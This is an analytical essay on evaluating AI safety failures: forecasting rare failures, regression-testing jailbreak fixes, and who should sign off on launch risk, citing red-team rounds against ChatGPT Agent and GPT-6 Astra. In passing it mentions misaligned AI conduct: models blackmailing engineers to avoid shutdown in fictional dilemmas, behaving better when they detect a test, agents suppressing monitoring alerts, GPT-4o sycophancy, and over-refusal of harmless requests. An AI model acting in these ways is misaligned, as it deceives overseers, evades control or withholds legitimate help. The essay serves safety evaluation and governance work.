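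Tests with adaptive automated attackers, like those OpenAI ran on GPT-6 Astra, are better evidence of what a determined attacker can achieve than a replay is, but they don't show how many such attackers there will be.

A team can also choose a forecasting method that is less likely to underestimate the number of failures, which is the more dangerous error. Many accuracy measures treat a forecast that is ten times too low as no worse than one that is ten times too high. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces a scoring method that lets a team penalize underestimates more heavily.

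### Forecasting spontaneous failures

Past traffic is a much better guide to accidental failures than to ones people cause deliberately. A customer whose disk is full gives the office agent vague instructions for the same reasons as before, and doesn't keep rewording them to make the agent delete the wrong files. Customers who lose files this way also don't post instructions for reproducing the failure.

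The office agent fails about once in 200,000 sessions, which is at OpenAI's limit. A replay of a million sessions would include about 100 with a full disk and vague instructions, and the agent would delete files in about five of them. With so few failures, the forecast for ten million sessions would range from about 16 to 117 failures. If the team already knows what triggers the failure, it can pick out those 100 sessions and replay each one 100 times. Those 10,000 extra runs would produce about 500 failures and narrow the forecast to between about 40 and 60. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for rare failures, in which the team oversamples risky conversations and then corrects for the oversampling.

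Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. A model that can tell might behave unusually well. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records came from tests or from real use. It classified at least 98.9 per cent of the records from ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.1 per cent of the replayed conversations and 5.4 per cent of the real ones.

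Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their actions depend on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the team wants to forecast. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 sessions in which its staff used a coding agent. At first, a model that compared real and imitated sessions mistook the imitation for the real session only 11.6 per cent of the time. After OpenAI gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would produce.

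OpenAI used a simulation of this kind before launching GPT-6 Astra. In more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful evidence about fairly common problems, but a failure that never appeared in 54,000 tasks could still occur as often as about once in 18,000 tasks.

The main weakness of these forecasts is that they can miss failures that come with new abilities. Customers give a more capable agent work they wouldn't have trusted to the old one, and it may fail at that work in new ways. If the old office agent could only edit documents and the new one can manage a company's servers, replaying old sessions won't show how often the new agent takes a server down.

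## Testing whether a fix works

The hypothetical company may not accept two expected successes a month, so its engineers try to repair the model. Checking a repair is difficult because the unrepaired model also behaves well on nearly every try. If the team reran the tester's prompts 1,000 times and saw no dangerous answers, that would be weak evidence that the repair worked, since the old model would also produce none about two times in three.

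### Where engineers can make a fix

Engineers can retrain the model, put a classifier around it, change the instructions it receives with every conversation, or remove a tool it uses. The times below are rough.

| Fix | Usual time | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model | A week or more, plus new safety tests | Unrelated abilities, and earlier fixes |
| Adding or retraining a classifier | Days to weeks | Harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones |
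| Changing the standing instructions | Hours | Helpfulness in ordinary conversations |
| Removing a tool | Hours | Every legitimate use of that tool |

Retraining takes longest partly because it produces a new model, and the company's existing safety results are for the old one. Adding a classifier can be quicker, though 18 days still passed between Anthropic suspending Claude Fable 5 and announcing its return with a new classifier.

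Flaws in the surrounding software can take much less time to fix. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. CAISI could bypass the agent's protections about half the time by combining these flaws with a trick that hijacked the agent. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company fixed both flaws within one business day.

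New instructions are easy to write, but they can help one model much more than another. OpenAI gave its models workplace tasks designed to provoke mistakes, with and without instructions about when to ask the user for approval. The instructions cut the rate of bad outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Astra leaked data about as often with the instructions (4.5 per cent) as without them (4.3 per cent).

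Removing a tool wouldn't help the hypothetical team, because the danger is in the text of the answer. An extra instruction might help a little, but the tester's prompt already gets the model to ignore its safety training, so it may get past an instruction too. With four days left, a classifier is the most realistic choice.

### Building the regression test

A regression test is a stored test that the company reruns on every new version to see whether an old failure has returned. For ordinary software, one run is often enough. For a failure that appears only sometimes, the team needs several kinds of prompt, a set number of runs, and a rule for passing. It might choose these:

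| Prompts | What they check | Runs | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wordings that caused the four failures | Whether the reported failure is gone | 10,000 | No dangerous answers |
| Close variants, such as paraphrases and translations | Whether the fix depends on the exact words | 10,000 | No dangerous answers |
| Variants that the people making the fix have never seen | Whether the fix covers the whole type of prompt | 75,000 | No dangerous answers |
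| Harmless requests that look similar | Whether the fix blocks too much | 2,000 on each version | Refusals rise by at most 1 percentage point |

The unseen variants are the most important because engineers who can see the test prompts will tend to adjust the fix until those prompts pass, even if they don't mean to. Another team or an outside evaluator should write these variants and keep them from the engineers. If the repaired model fails on one, the engineers will need to look at it, so the next round will need new variants.

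The team wants to show that the failure rate has fallen tenfold, from 1 in 2,500 to below 1 in 25,000. This takes about 75,000 runs without a failure, because the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n such runs is about 3/n. At two cents a run, the test would cost $1,500.

A "tenfold" reduction is measured from an uncertain starting rate. If the true rate was originally at the bottom of the tester's interval, 1.1 in 10,000, the same result would show less than a threefold fall. The team should therefore set the pass rule as a maximum failure rate of 1 in 25,000, rather than as an improvement. Even at that rate, 5,000 tries a month would produce 2.4 successes a year on average, with a 91 per cent chance of at least one. Cutting that chance to 1 per cent would require a much lower failure rate, which would take about 18 million runs without a failure to demonstrate, costing about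 $360,000.

The unseen variants should include as many different wordings as possible. Suppose that after the fix, 1 wording in 1,000 still triggers the failure on 4 per cent of tries, for an average failure rate of 1 in 25,000. If the team runs 75,000 wordings once each, it has a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures and wrongly passing the fix. If it runs 750 wordings 100 times each, that chance rises to about 48 per cent, because the 750 may include none of the bad ones. A language model can write 75,000 prompts, much as one wrote the 7,725 rewordings that Angell and colleagues studied.

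The team has to set the number of runs and the pass rule before it starts testing. If it sees a failure, does another 75,000 runs and counts only the second batch, its chance of passing a fix whose failure rate is exactly at the ceiling nearly doubles, to just under 10 per cent.

A test that allows no failures can also reject a good fix. A fix that cut the failure rate to 1 in 250,000, ten times better than required, would fail the test about a quarter of the time. The team could decide in advance to allow one failure in about 119,000 runs, which gives the same 95 per cent confidence and would pass the good fix about 92 per cent of the time. However, the company might have to explain why it launched a model that had failed during its final test.

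Reading the results will probably take longer than producing them. A grader that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless answers would flag about 750 of the 75,000. If the specialists can read 233 answers in a day or two, they would need three to six days to read all 750. If the grader also misses a quarter of the dangerous answers, the team needs about 100,000 runs to support the same claim.

The harmless requests might include a nurse asking how to treat the victims of a chemical attack, or a student asking about the history of one. Suppose customers send a million of these requests a month. If the fix blocks an extra 1 per cent of them, 10,000 more go unanswered each month to prevent about two dangerous answers. That may well be justified when the answers could help kill many people, but the company should know how many harmless requests the fix would block before it decides. Running 2,000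 such requests through both versions would usually reveal a rise in refusals from 1 to 2 per cent.

A spontaneous failure with a known trigger takes far fewer runs to test. The team can fill the office agent's disk and give it vague instructions, and 600 runs without a wrong deletion would show that the rate has fallen from 1 in 20 to below 1 in 200. The harmless cases would be sessions in which the user does want files deleted, because an agent that never deleted anything would also pass the main test.

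### When there isn't enough time or money

The team can avoid most of the runs by testing a classifier separately from the model. A classifier that checks answers will reduce successes tenfold if it blocks nine in ten of the dangerous ones. The team could test it on 29 dangerous answers, and if it blocks them all, they can be 95 per cent confident that it blocks at least nine in ten.

The tester has only four of the 29 answers she needs, and at the original failure rate it would take about 62,500 more tries to get the other 25. The team could get them faster from a version of the model without refusals, but the classifier may recognize those answers more easily than ones that came from the tester's prompt. The answers also have to differ from one another, since testing the classifier on 29 near-copies would show little more than testing it on one.

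If the fix is retraining, importance sampling might reduce the number of runs by a factor of 10 to 20. This method would need an altered model that fails in the same ways as the repaired one, but the team has had little time to learn how the repaired model fails.

A smaller test supports only a weaker claim. After 7,500 clean runs, the team can say that the failure rate is probably below the original 1 in 2,500, but not how far below. It should then either delay the launch, or treat the fix as unproven and rely on access limits while testing continues.

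### The new Fable 5 classifier

Anthropic reports that its new classifier blocks Amazon's "fix this code" technique in over 99 per cent of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic didn't say how many more.

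The 99 per cent figure applies to one known technique, so it doesn't show how the classifier would handle a technique nobody has reported. It also applies to each attempt separately. If the classifier blocked exactly 99 per cent of attempts, independently of one another, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Anthropic can tolerate this because the technique only ever gave access to routine defensive work. A classifier guarding against help with a mass-casualty attack would have to block a larger share of attempts, or the company would have to limit how many times people could try.

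Classifiers can also make it harder to check a model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 in June, before Anthropic added the new classifier. Fable refused some of their prompts or passed them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and on one benchmark, ProgramBench, it passed on every prompt. A regression test therefore has to record which model answered each prompt, because a clean result might otherwise come from Opus 4.8.

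### GPT-6 Astra's regression tests

Before launching Astra, OpenAI tested the model and its safeguards against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and found no material regressions. Neither previously reported cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations on established jailbreaks produced qualifying attacks on ExploitBench, a test of a model's ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI found the jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits only through a separate search for new techniques.

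Without its outer safeguards, Astra had a refusal rate of 91.5 per cent in the cyber jailbreak tests (95 per cent interval 88.4 to 94.4), compared with 59.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol (53.9 to 64.1). Half the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so the test covered more than the kinds of attack Astra had trained on.

The comparison still makes Astra look better than it is, because the attackers designed the prompts to beat earlier models. Sol refused only 5.8 per cent of the high-risk biology prompts in the same set of tests, and OpenAI cautions that such scores don't represent real traffic. The width of the intervals also suggests that the cyber test used only a few hundred prompts. That many can show a large improvement, but ruling out a failure that occurs once in 2,500 tries would take far more.

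In OpenAI's biology tests of the model alone, Astra responded safely to 99.8 per cent of the most severe requests, up from 94.3 per cent for Sol. But it also needlessly refused 2.2 per cent of harmless requests, up from 1.1 per cent.

### Seven attacks on ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an earlier case in which an outside tester helped a company find and fix failures. Before the product launched in July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards over four rounds of testing and patching, starting with an older model and earlier safeguards. The institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI patched all seven, but at launch it had yet to give the institute the updated system for further testing.

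OpenAI also used past mistakes to test the monitor that reviews conversations about biology. The test was deliberately hard, combining borderline cases with jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. The new version caught 83.8 per cent of the dangerous content, and 64.7 per cent of its flags were correct. It still missed about a sixth of the dangerous content, even though the test included attacks OpenAI already knew about.

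*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that after OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities the testers had found, it was unclear how hard it would be to find more.

OpenAI partly answered this in September 2025. The institute had kept testing through GPT-5's launch in August and had sent more than a dozen detailed reports. These led OpenAI to change the product, change how it enforced its policies, and train the classifiers further. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, which would probably have got a real attacker banned. The institute's testers could also read the monitor's reasoning, which a real attacker could not do.

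That progress didn't carry over reliably to later models and other subjects. The institute developed a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify the final ones because of a configuration problem in the version OpenAI supplied. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and reduced the success rate of the best one from 10 per cent to zero. The institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its own testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the ones the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

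The effort it takes to find the next attack is therefore more informative than the number of attacks a company has patched. The hypothetical team could measure that effort by giving a second tester the repaired model for as many days as the first tester had and seeing whether she finds another way to get the same help. She would need the exact version the company plans to launch, or the company could end up with the same gap as GPT-5.5.

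### Whether a fix works beyond the test

Retraining can teach a model to pass a test without changing how it behaves elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) followed up earlier research in which models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. In experiments on older Claude models, training on cases similar to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

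Less direct training worked better. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

These experiments studied a model's decisions, not jailbreaks, so they are only indirect evidence about the tester's prompt. But the hypothetical engineers could easily make the same mistake. If they retrain the model on her wordings and a few hundred paraphrases, then test it on more paraphrases, it may pass every test and still give the help to someone who asks in a different way. The unseen variants should therefore include other ways of asking for that help, such as a role-play or a long series of small questions.

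A fix can also hide a failure instead of removing it. Training a model on bad advice in one field can make it misbehave in others, and developers can try to prevent this by presenting the bad advice as educational material. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested this on GPT-4.1 with bad advice about computer security. When another model had written the training answers, GPT-4.1 still misbehaved up to 29.8 per cent of the time on some questions if the prompt contained a triggering cue. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, it never misbehaved on these questions, with or without the cue. A team that retrains a model should therefore also test it on prompts that resemble the training material.

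A model may also behave better because it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI reports that outside evaluators often found statements in Astra's reasoning that it might be in a test. This matters more for the office agent than for the tester's prompt. An attacker would send the same words as the tester, giving the model the same reason to refuse, but the office agent might detect that somebody had filled the disk on purpose. Replayed sessions would therefore be a better test of the agent.

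## Who makes the decision and what they must write down

Nobody can prove in four days that a fix works perfectly, so somebody at the hypothetical company has to accept the remaining risk. It shouldn't be the person responsible for the launch date. An executive who has promised the model to customers and investors will face the consequences of a delay immediately, while the attack that a delay might prevent may never happen, and if it does, it may never be traced to the model. The executive could still make the right decision, but others would have little reason to trust it.

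### Two launches that went ahead despite doubts

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Forecasters expected freezing weather, and the engineers feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints would be too stiff to work. They recommended waiting until the temperature was at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. NASA's booster managers challenged them on a conference call. The engineers' evidence was patchy, since hot gas had leaked past the seals on the coldest flight but also on a warm one.

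Thiokol's managers asked for a break, during which a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation without giving the engineers a vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

The head of engineering later told the presidential commission on the accident that a contractor normally had to prove its rocket was ready to fly, but that evening he felt NASA wanted proof that it wasn't. Nobody could prove that, because no shuttle had flown in such cold. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the officials with final authority over the launch had never heard about the engineers' objection.

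The hypothetical company could easily put its tester in the same position. She can't prove that anyone will use her prompt to kill people, because nobody can measure how often a successful prompt leads to an attack. If the company requires that proof to stop the launch, she will lose the argument however good her evidence is.

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 did far less damage, but the company also went ahead because it gave favourable results more weight than doubts that nobody could quantify. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. Automated tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they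 hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no launch test for it.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours, and even a fast one couldn't take back a dangerous answer that a user had already received.

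OpenAI admitted that launching had been the wrong decision. It said it would treat behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, and would act on testers' impressions even when user trials looked good. It also added sycophancy tests to its launch reviews, planned an optional early-testing phase for volunteers, and promised to publish the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones. Its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 is consistent with treating behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch. None of the changes gave the decision to someone without a stake in the launch.

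### A more senior signature for a greater risk

The US military decides who may accept a risk according to how large it is. Its rules are in MIL-STD-882E, the Defense Department's standard for managing hazards in the systems it develops, tests, uses and disposes of. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* dates the current text to September 2023. Engineers rate the severity and probability of each hazard, then find the risk level in a grid, reproduced here from a presentation published by NDIA, a defence industry association:

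| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A hazard is catastrophic if it could kill someone. No matter how improbable it is, a catastrophic hazard is rated at least Medium unless the engineers eliminate it.

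The risk level determines who has to sign. Under the previous version of the standard, according to NDIA (2005), a program manager could accept a Medium risk, but a program executive officer had to accept a Serious one. Only the component acquisition executive, who oversees purchasing for a whole service such as the Army, could accept a High risk. The program manager has to deliver the system on time, so this rule takes decisions about the worst risks away from the person with the most interest in the schedule.

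AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document* explains that a representative of the system's users must also formally agree to accept Serious and High risks. If later mishaps show that a risk was greater than people believed, somebody has to accept the revised risk. Since March 2007 the department has also required acceptance before any people or equipment are exposed to the hazard. This includes exposure during testing, which NDIA's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) treats separately from putting a system into service. Under the same rule, an AI company would need signed acceptance of the risk before testing a dangerous model with its safeguards off, the kind of test OpenAI ran before the attack on Hugging Face.

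Under the standard's suggested ranges, a hazard is Probable if it has between a 1 in 100 and a 1 in 10 chance of occurring during the system's life, and Remote if the chance is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. Suppose the hypothetical company launches its chatbot without a fix and offers it for one year. The higher of the earlier estimates of the chance of an attack, 2.4 per cent, makes the risk High, and the lower one, 0.024 per cent, makes it Serious. The team doesn't know which figure is closer, but in either case a program manager couldn't accept the risk. An estimate too uncertain to settle whether to release the model may therefore still be good enough to determine who should decide.

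The grid is still crude, with one death and 1,000 deaths in the same column. The user representative's role is also hard to copy, because the people most at risk from the tester's prompt aren't the chatbot's users. An outside evaluator or a public body would be the closest substitute.

### Who decides at the three developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all leave release decisions mainly to people inside the company. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the chief executive or a designee decides. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, the group furthest removed from the launch schedule, oversees those decisions. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that OpenAI announced in September 2024 that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair the committee and that Sam Altman,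 the chief executive, was no longer a member. Paul Christiano, a current member and former head of safety at the US government's AI testing centre, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) that developers should probably slow down now.

A board committee can only act on what it hears, however, and the hypothetical committee would need to hear about the tester's finding within four days. It also depends on specialists lower in the company. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) records that in August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. The change may put safety specialists closer to the people building the models, but it may also make it harder to tell who was responsible for objecting.

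Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated officer normally decide whether to release a model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can appoint directors, are also involved when a model is a large advance in capability. Mowshowitz considers these veto points among the most important parts of the policy, though he regards the whole document as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time.

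Google DeepMind gives the decision to an internal governance body, which has to approve a safety case. Its February 2025 framework named several bodies that might review the response to a dangerous capability, including the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council. A council includes people who aren't responsible for the launch date, but each member may assume that someone else has checked the evidence.

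Commercial pressure is strongest at the top of a company. In September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing potentially record-breaking share offerings. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them trying to convince investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. Moving the decision up the hierarchy, as the military does, could therefore give it to the person with the most to lose from a delay. The hypothetical company would do better to give it to the chair of a board safety committee, who has the authority to stop a launch but no sales target. The head of safety would make a written recommendation, and the chief executive could argue for the launch but not approve it.

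### What the law requires and what companies have promised

The most detailed rules on accepting risk come from the European Union. Under its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, companies define in advance what level of risk they will accept, add a safety margin, and go ahead only if every systemic risk is acceptable. They also send regulators a Model Report explaining their reasons. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the underlying law, the AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules for these models.

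OpenAI follows the Code through its Frontier Governance Framework. If the residual risk is too high, the company won't deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, staff document why and list foreseeable conditions that would invalidate their reasoning. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the report on each of its most capable models. The board of its Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees these risks for EU purposes.

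California's SB 53 lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires developers to get the state's permission before releasing a model.

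US government testers have had early access to some models since 2024, and President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 also concerns access before release. An executive order directs federal agencies and can impose a duty on a company only if a statute already gives the government that power. Much of the testing therefore depends on companies' cooperation. In August, for example, OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organizations to evaluate Astra's cyber abilities before deployment, Help Net Security reported. After a launch, the government does have legal powers it can use. Export controls, for example, forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5.

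Most of the other promises are voluntary, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The companies' own safety policies are also voluntary where they go beyond the law. OpenAI (2026) keeps the practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework, separate from the Frontier Governance Framework. SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes under that law, so a promise in that framework carries more legal weight than one in a separate voluntary policy.

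Anthropic has a similar division between its compliance framework and its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, complains that the compliance framework is weaker and contains nothing binding about models used inside the company. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes a public reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed to costly decisions the company had made for safety, such as delaying Mythos and filtering biology requests aggressively. Those decisions are evidence of good intentions, but they don't oblige the company to make the same choice next time.

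### Checks from outside the decision

Developers also judge how serious a reported jailbreak is. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) objects that companies often use unpublished criteria, so one may treat a finding as top severity while another barely reacts. Companies have a reason to understate severity because they like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. He says that even with those connections, companies dispute the severity of his findings and decide for themselves when to fix them. He stands to gain from more outside testing, but the dispute over Fable 5 was also partly about whether the developer had graded a jailbreak too leniently.

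Some reports get no grade. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want researchers to be able to appeal a grade to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to count the case in published statistics. The hypothetical company could give its own tester the same right. If the launch team judged her finding minor, she could ask an outside weapons specialist to read the four answers.

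METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report are a broader check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A company that relied on the review's conclusion without its reasons might wrongly assume that the next, more capable model was safe too.

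METR's review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

METR had much more access for a second review, on the risks of automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's accompanying analysis of how fast the company's research was speeding up. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check,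 but argued that the redacted details could help other developers go faster.

Both reviews appeared months after the models they covered, which is too late to help with a launch. Evaluators who already work inside a company could respond sooner. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026 and promised them access to some of the internal resources its own researchers use.

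Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman pledged in September. The first assessments cover training and internal use, so they wouldn't give the hypothetical team a second opinion on its launch.

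A company's own staff may know about problems that outside reviewers can't see. In November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted the companies could safely release their strongest unreleased models. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* relays accounts of tests in which the models were difficult, or at times impossible, to control. Some employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some employees believed the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

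OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal didn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that Anthropic had already delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for one recent model to strengthen security.

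The number of sources makes the report hard to dismiss, but readers can't tell which models the employees meant or whether their doubts reached the people making release decisions. A company that records objections before each launch could answer the second question.

### Whether to put it in writing

Company lawyers may well advise against keeping such a record. If someone uses the chatbot to plan an attack, the victims' families could use the record to show a court that the company had known about the failure, estimated how many people might die, and launched anyway. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that fear of negligence claims could discourage developers from documenting risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who cite this warning, suspect that the same fear leads some companies to ignore jailbreak reports. Specific public promises are risky too. ZURB's *Anthropic left Opus 4.6 live after it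 produced banned content* reports that a lawyer told TechCrunch a company that breaks such a promise may face a deceptive-marketing claim.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI supports some of these fears. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. He accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, of creating a public nuisance, and of breaking the state's law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint uses the company's own publications against it, including an October report that agents inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

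But Bonta also criticizes OpenAI for disclosing too little. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, he alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified. No court has yet tested the allegations. Even so, writing less would not have protected a company from the complaint that it disclosed too little.

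Avoiding a formal record also wouldn't hide what the hypothetical company knew. In a lawsuit, the other side could probably obtain the tester's logs and her colleagues' messages about them, and offer its own explanation of why the company launched. A record made at the time would let the company show that it repeated the test, built a fix and listened to objections. Courts consider this sort of evidence when deciding whether someone took reasonable care. The record would hurt a careless company, but that gives its executives a reason to be careful.

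A jury might punish a company for putting a number on acceptable deaths, even if the company had been more careful than a rival that never made an estimate. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by giving honest safety records some legal protection, as US aviation does for pilots who report their own mistakes. Without such protection, companies will be tempted to write records so vague that they're useless.

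A form also can't make people take a decision seriously. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in October 2026 and argued that the industry's problem was its culture more than any specific rule. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agrees that determined people can get around any rule. A good record at least makes it harder to do this unnoticed, because someone has to sign a statement that colleagues know is false or incomplete.

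### A decision record for the example

The record should fit on one page so that the person accepting the risk will read all of it. In this example, a second team repeated the test and engineers added a classifier to check answers, both within the four days. The company decided beforehand to accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of contributing to a mass-casualty attack.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
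| Finding | One type of prompt gets usable help with a mass-casualty attack. The tester saw 4 successes in 10,000 tries on the version due for launch. |
| Reproduction | A second team saw 4 more in 10,000. The combined rate is 4 per 10,000 (95 per cent interval 1.7 to 7.9). A weapons specialist judged all 8 answers usable. |
| Severity | About 1,000 deaths per attack (range 100 to 5,000). |
| Exploitability | One answer costs $25 to $116 in queries on average, once someone has the prompt. Two outside specialists think fewer than 1 success in 10,000 would lead to an attack, but nobody has measured this. |
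| Exposure | 3,700 to 6,600 tries a month, based on past conversations. Without a fix, 0.6 to 5.2 successes a month, and far more if someone posts a wording that works. |
| Other models | An open-weight model gives equivalent help in 1 answer in 50. Between half and nine in ten of successful users would probably have used it instead. |
| Fix evidence | The classifier blocked all 8 answers, so it could still miss up to 31 per cent of similar ones. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1 to 1.5 per cent. The 75,000-run test on unseen variants is not finished. |
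| Containment | The company suspends an account after 100 tries of this type. A separate system counts them, so a prompt that fools the classifier still counts. |
| Residual risk | Up to 7.5 successes a year at 5,000 tries a month, or 20 at the top of both ranges. If 1 in 10,000 leads to an attack, the yearly chance of an attack is 0.075 to 0.2 per cent. The company's limit is 0.1 per cent. |
| Dissent | The tester objects to launching now. She thinks 8 answers are too few to test a classifier, and expects attackers to find a wording that gets past it. |
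| Accepted by | The chair of the board's safety committee, by name, with the date. The head of safety's recommendation is attached. |
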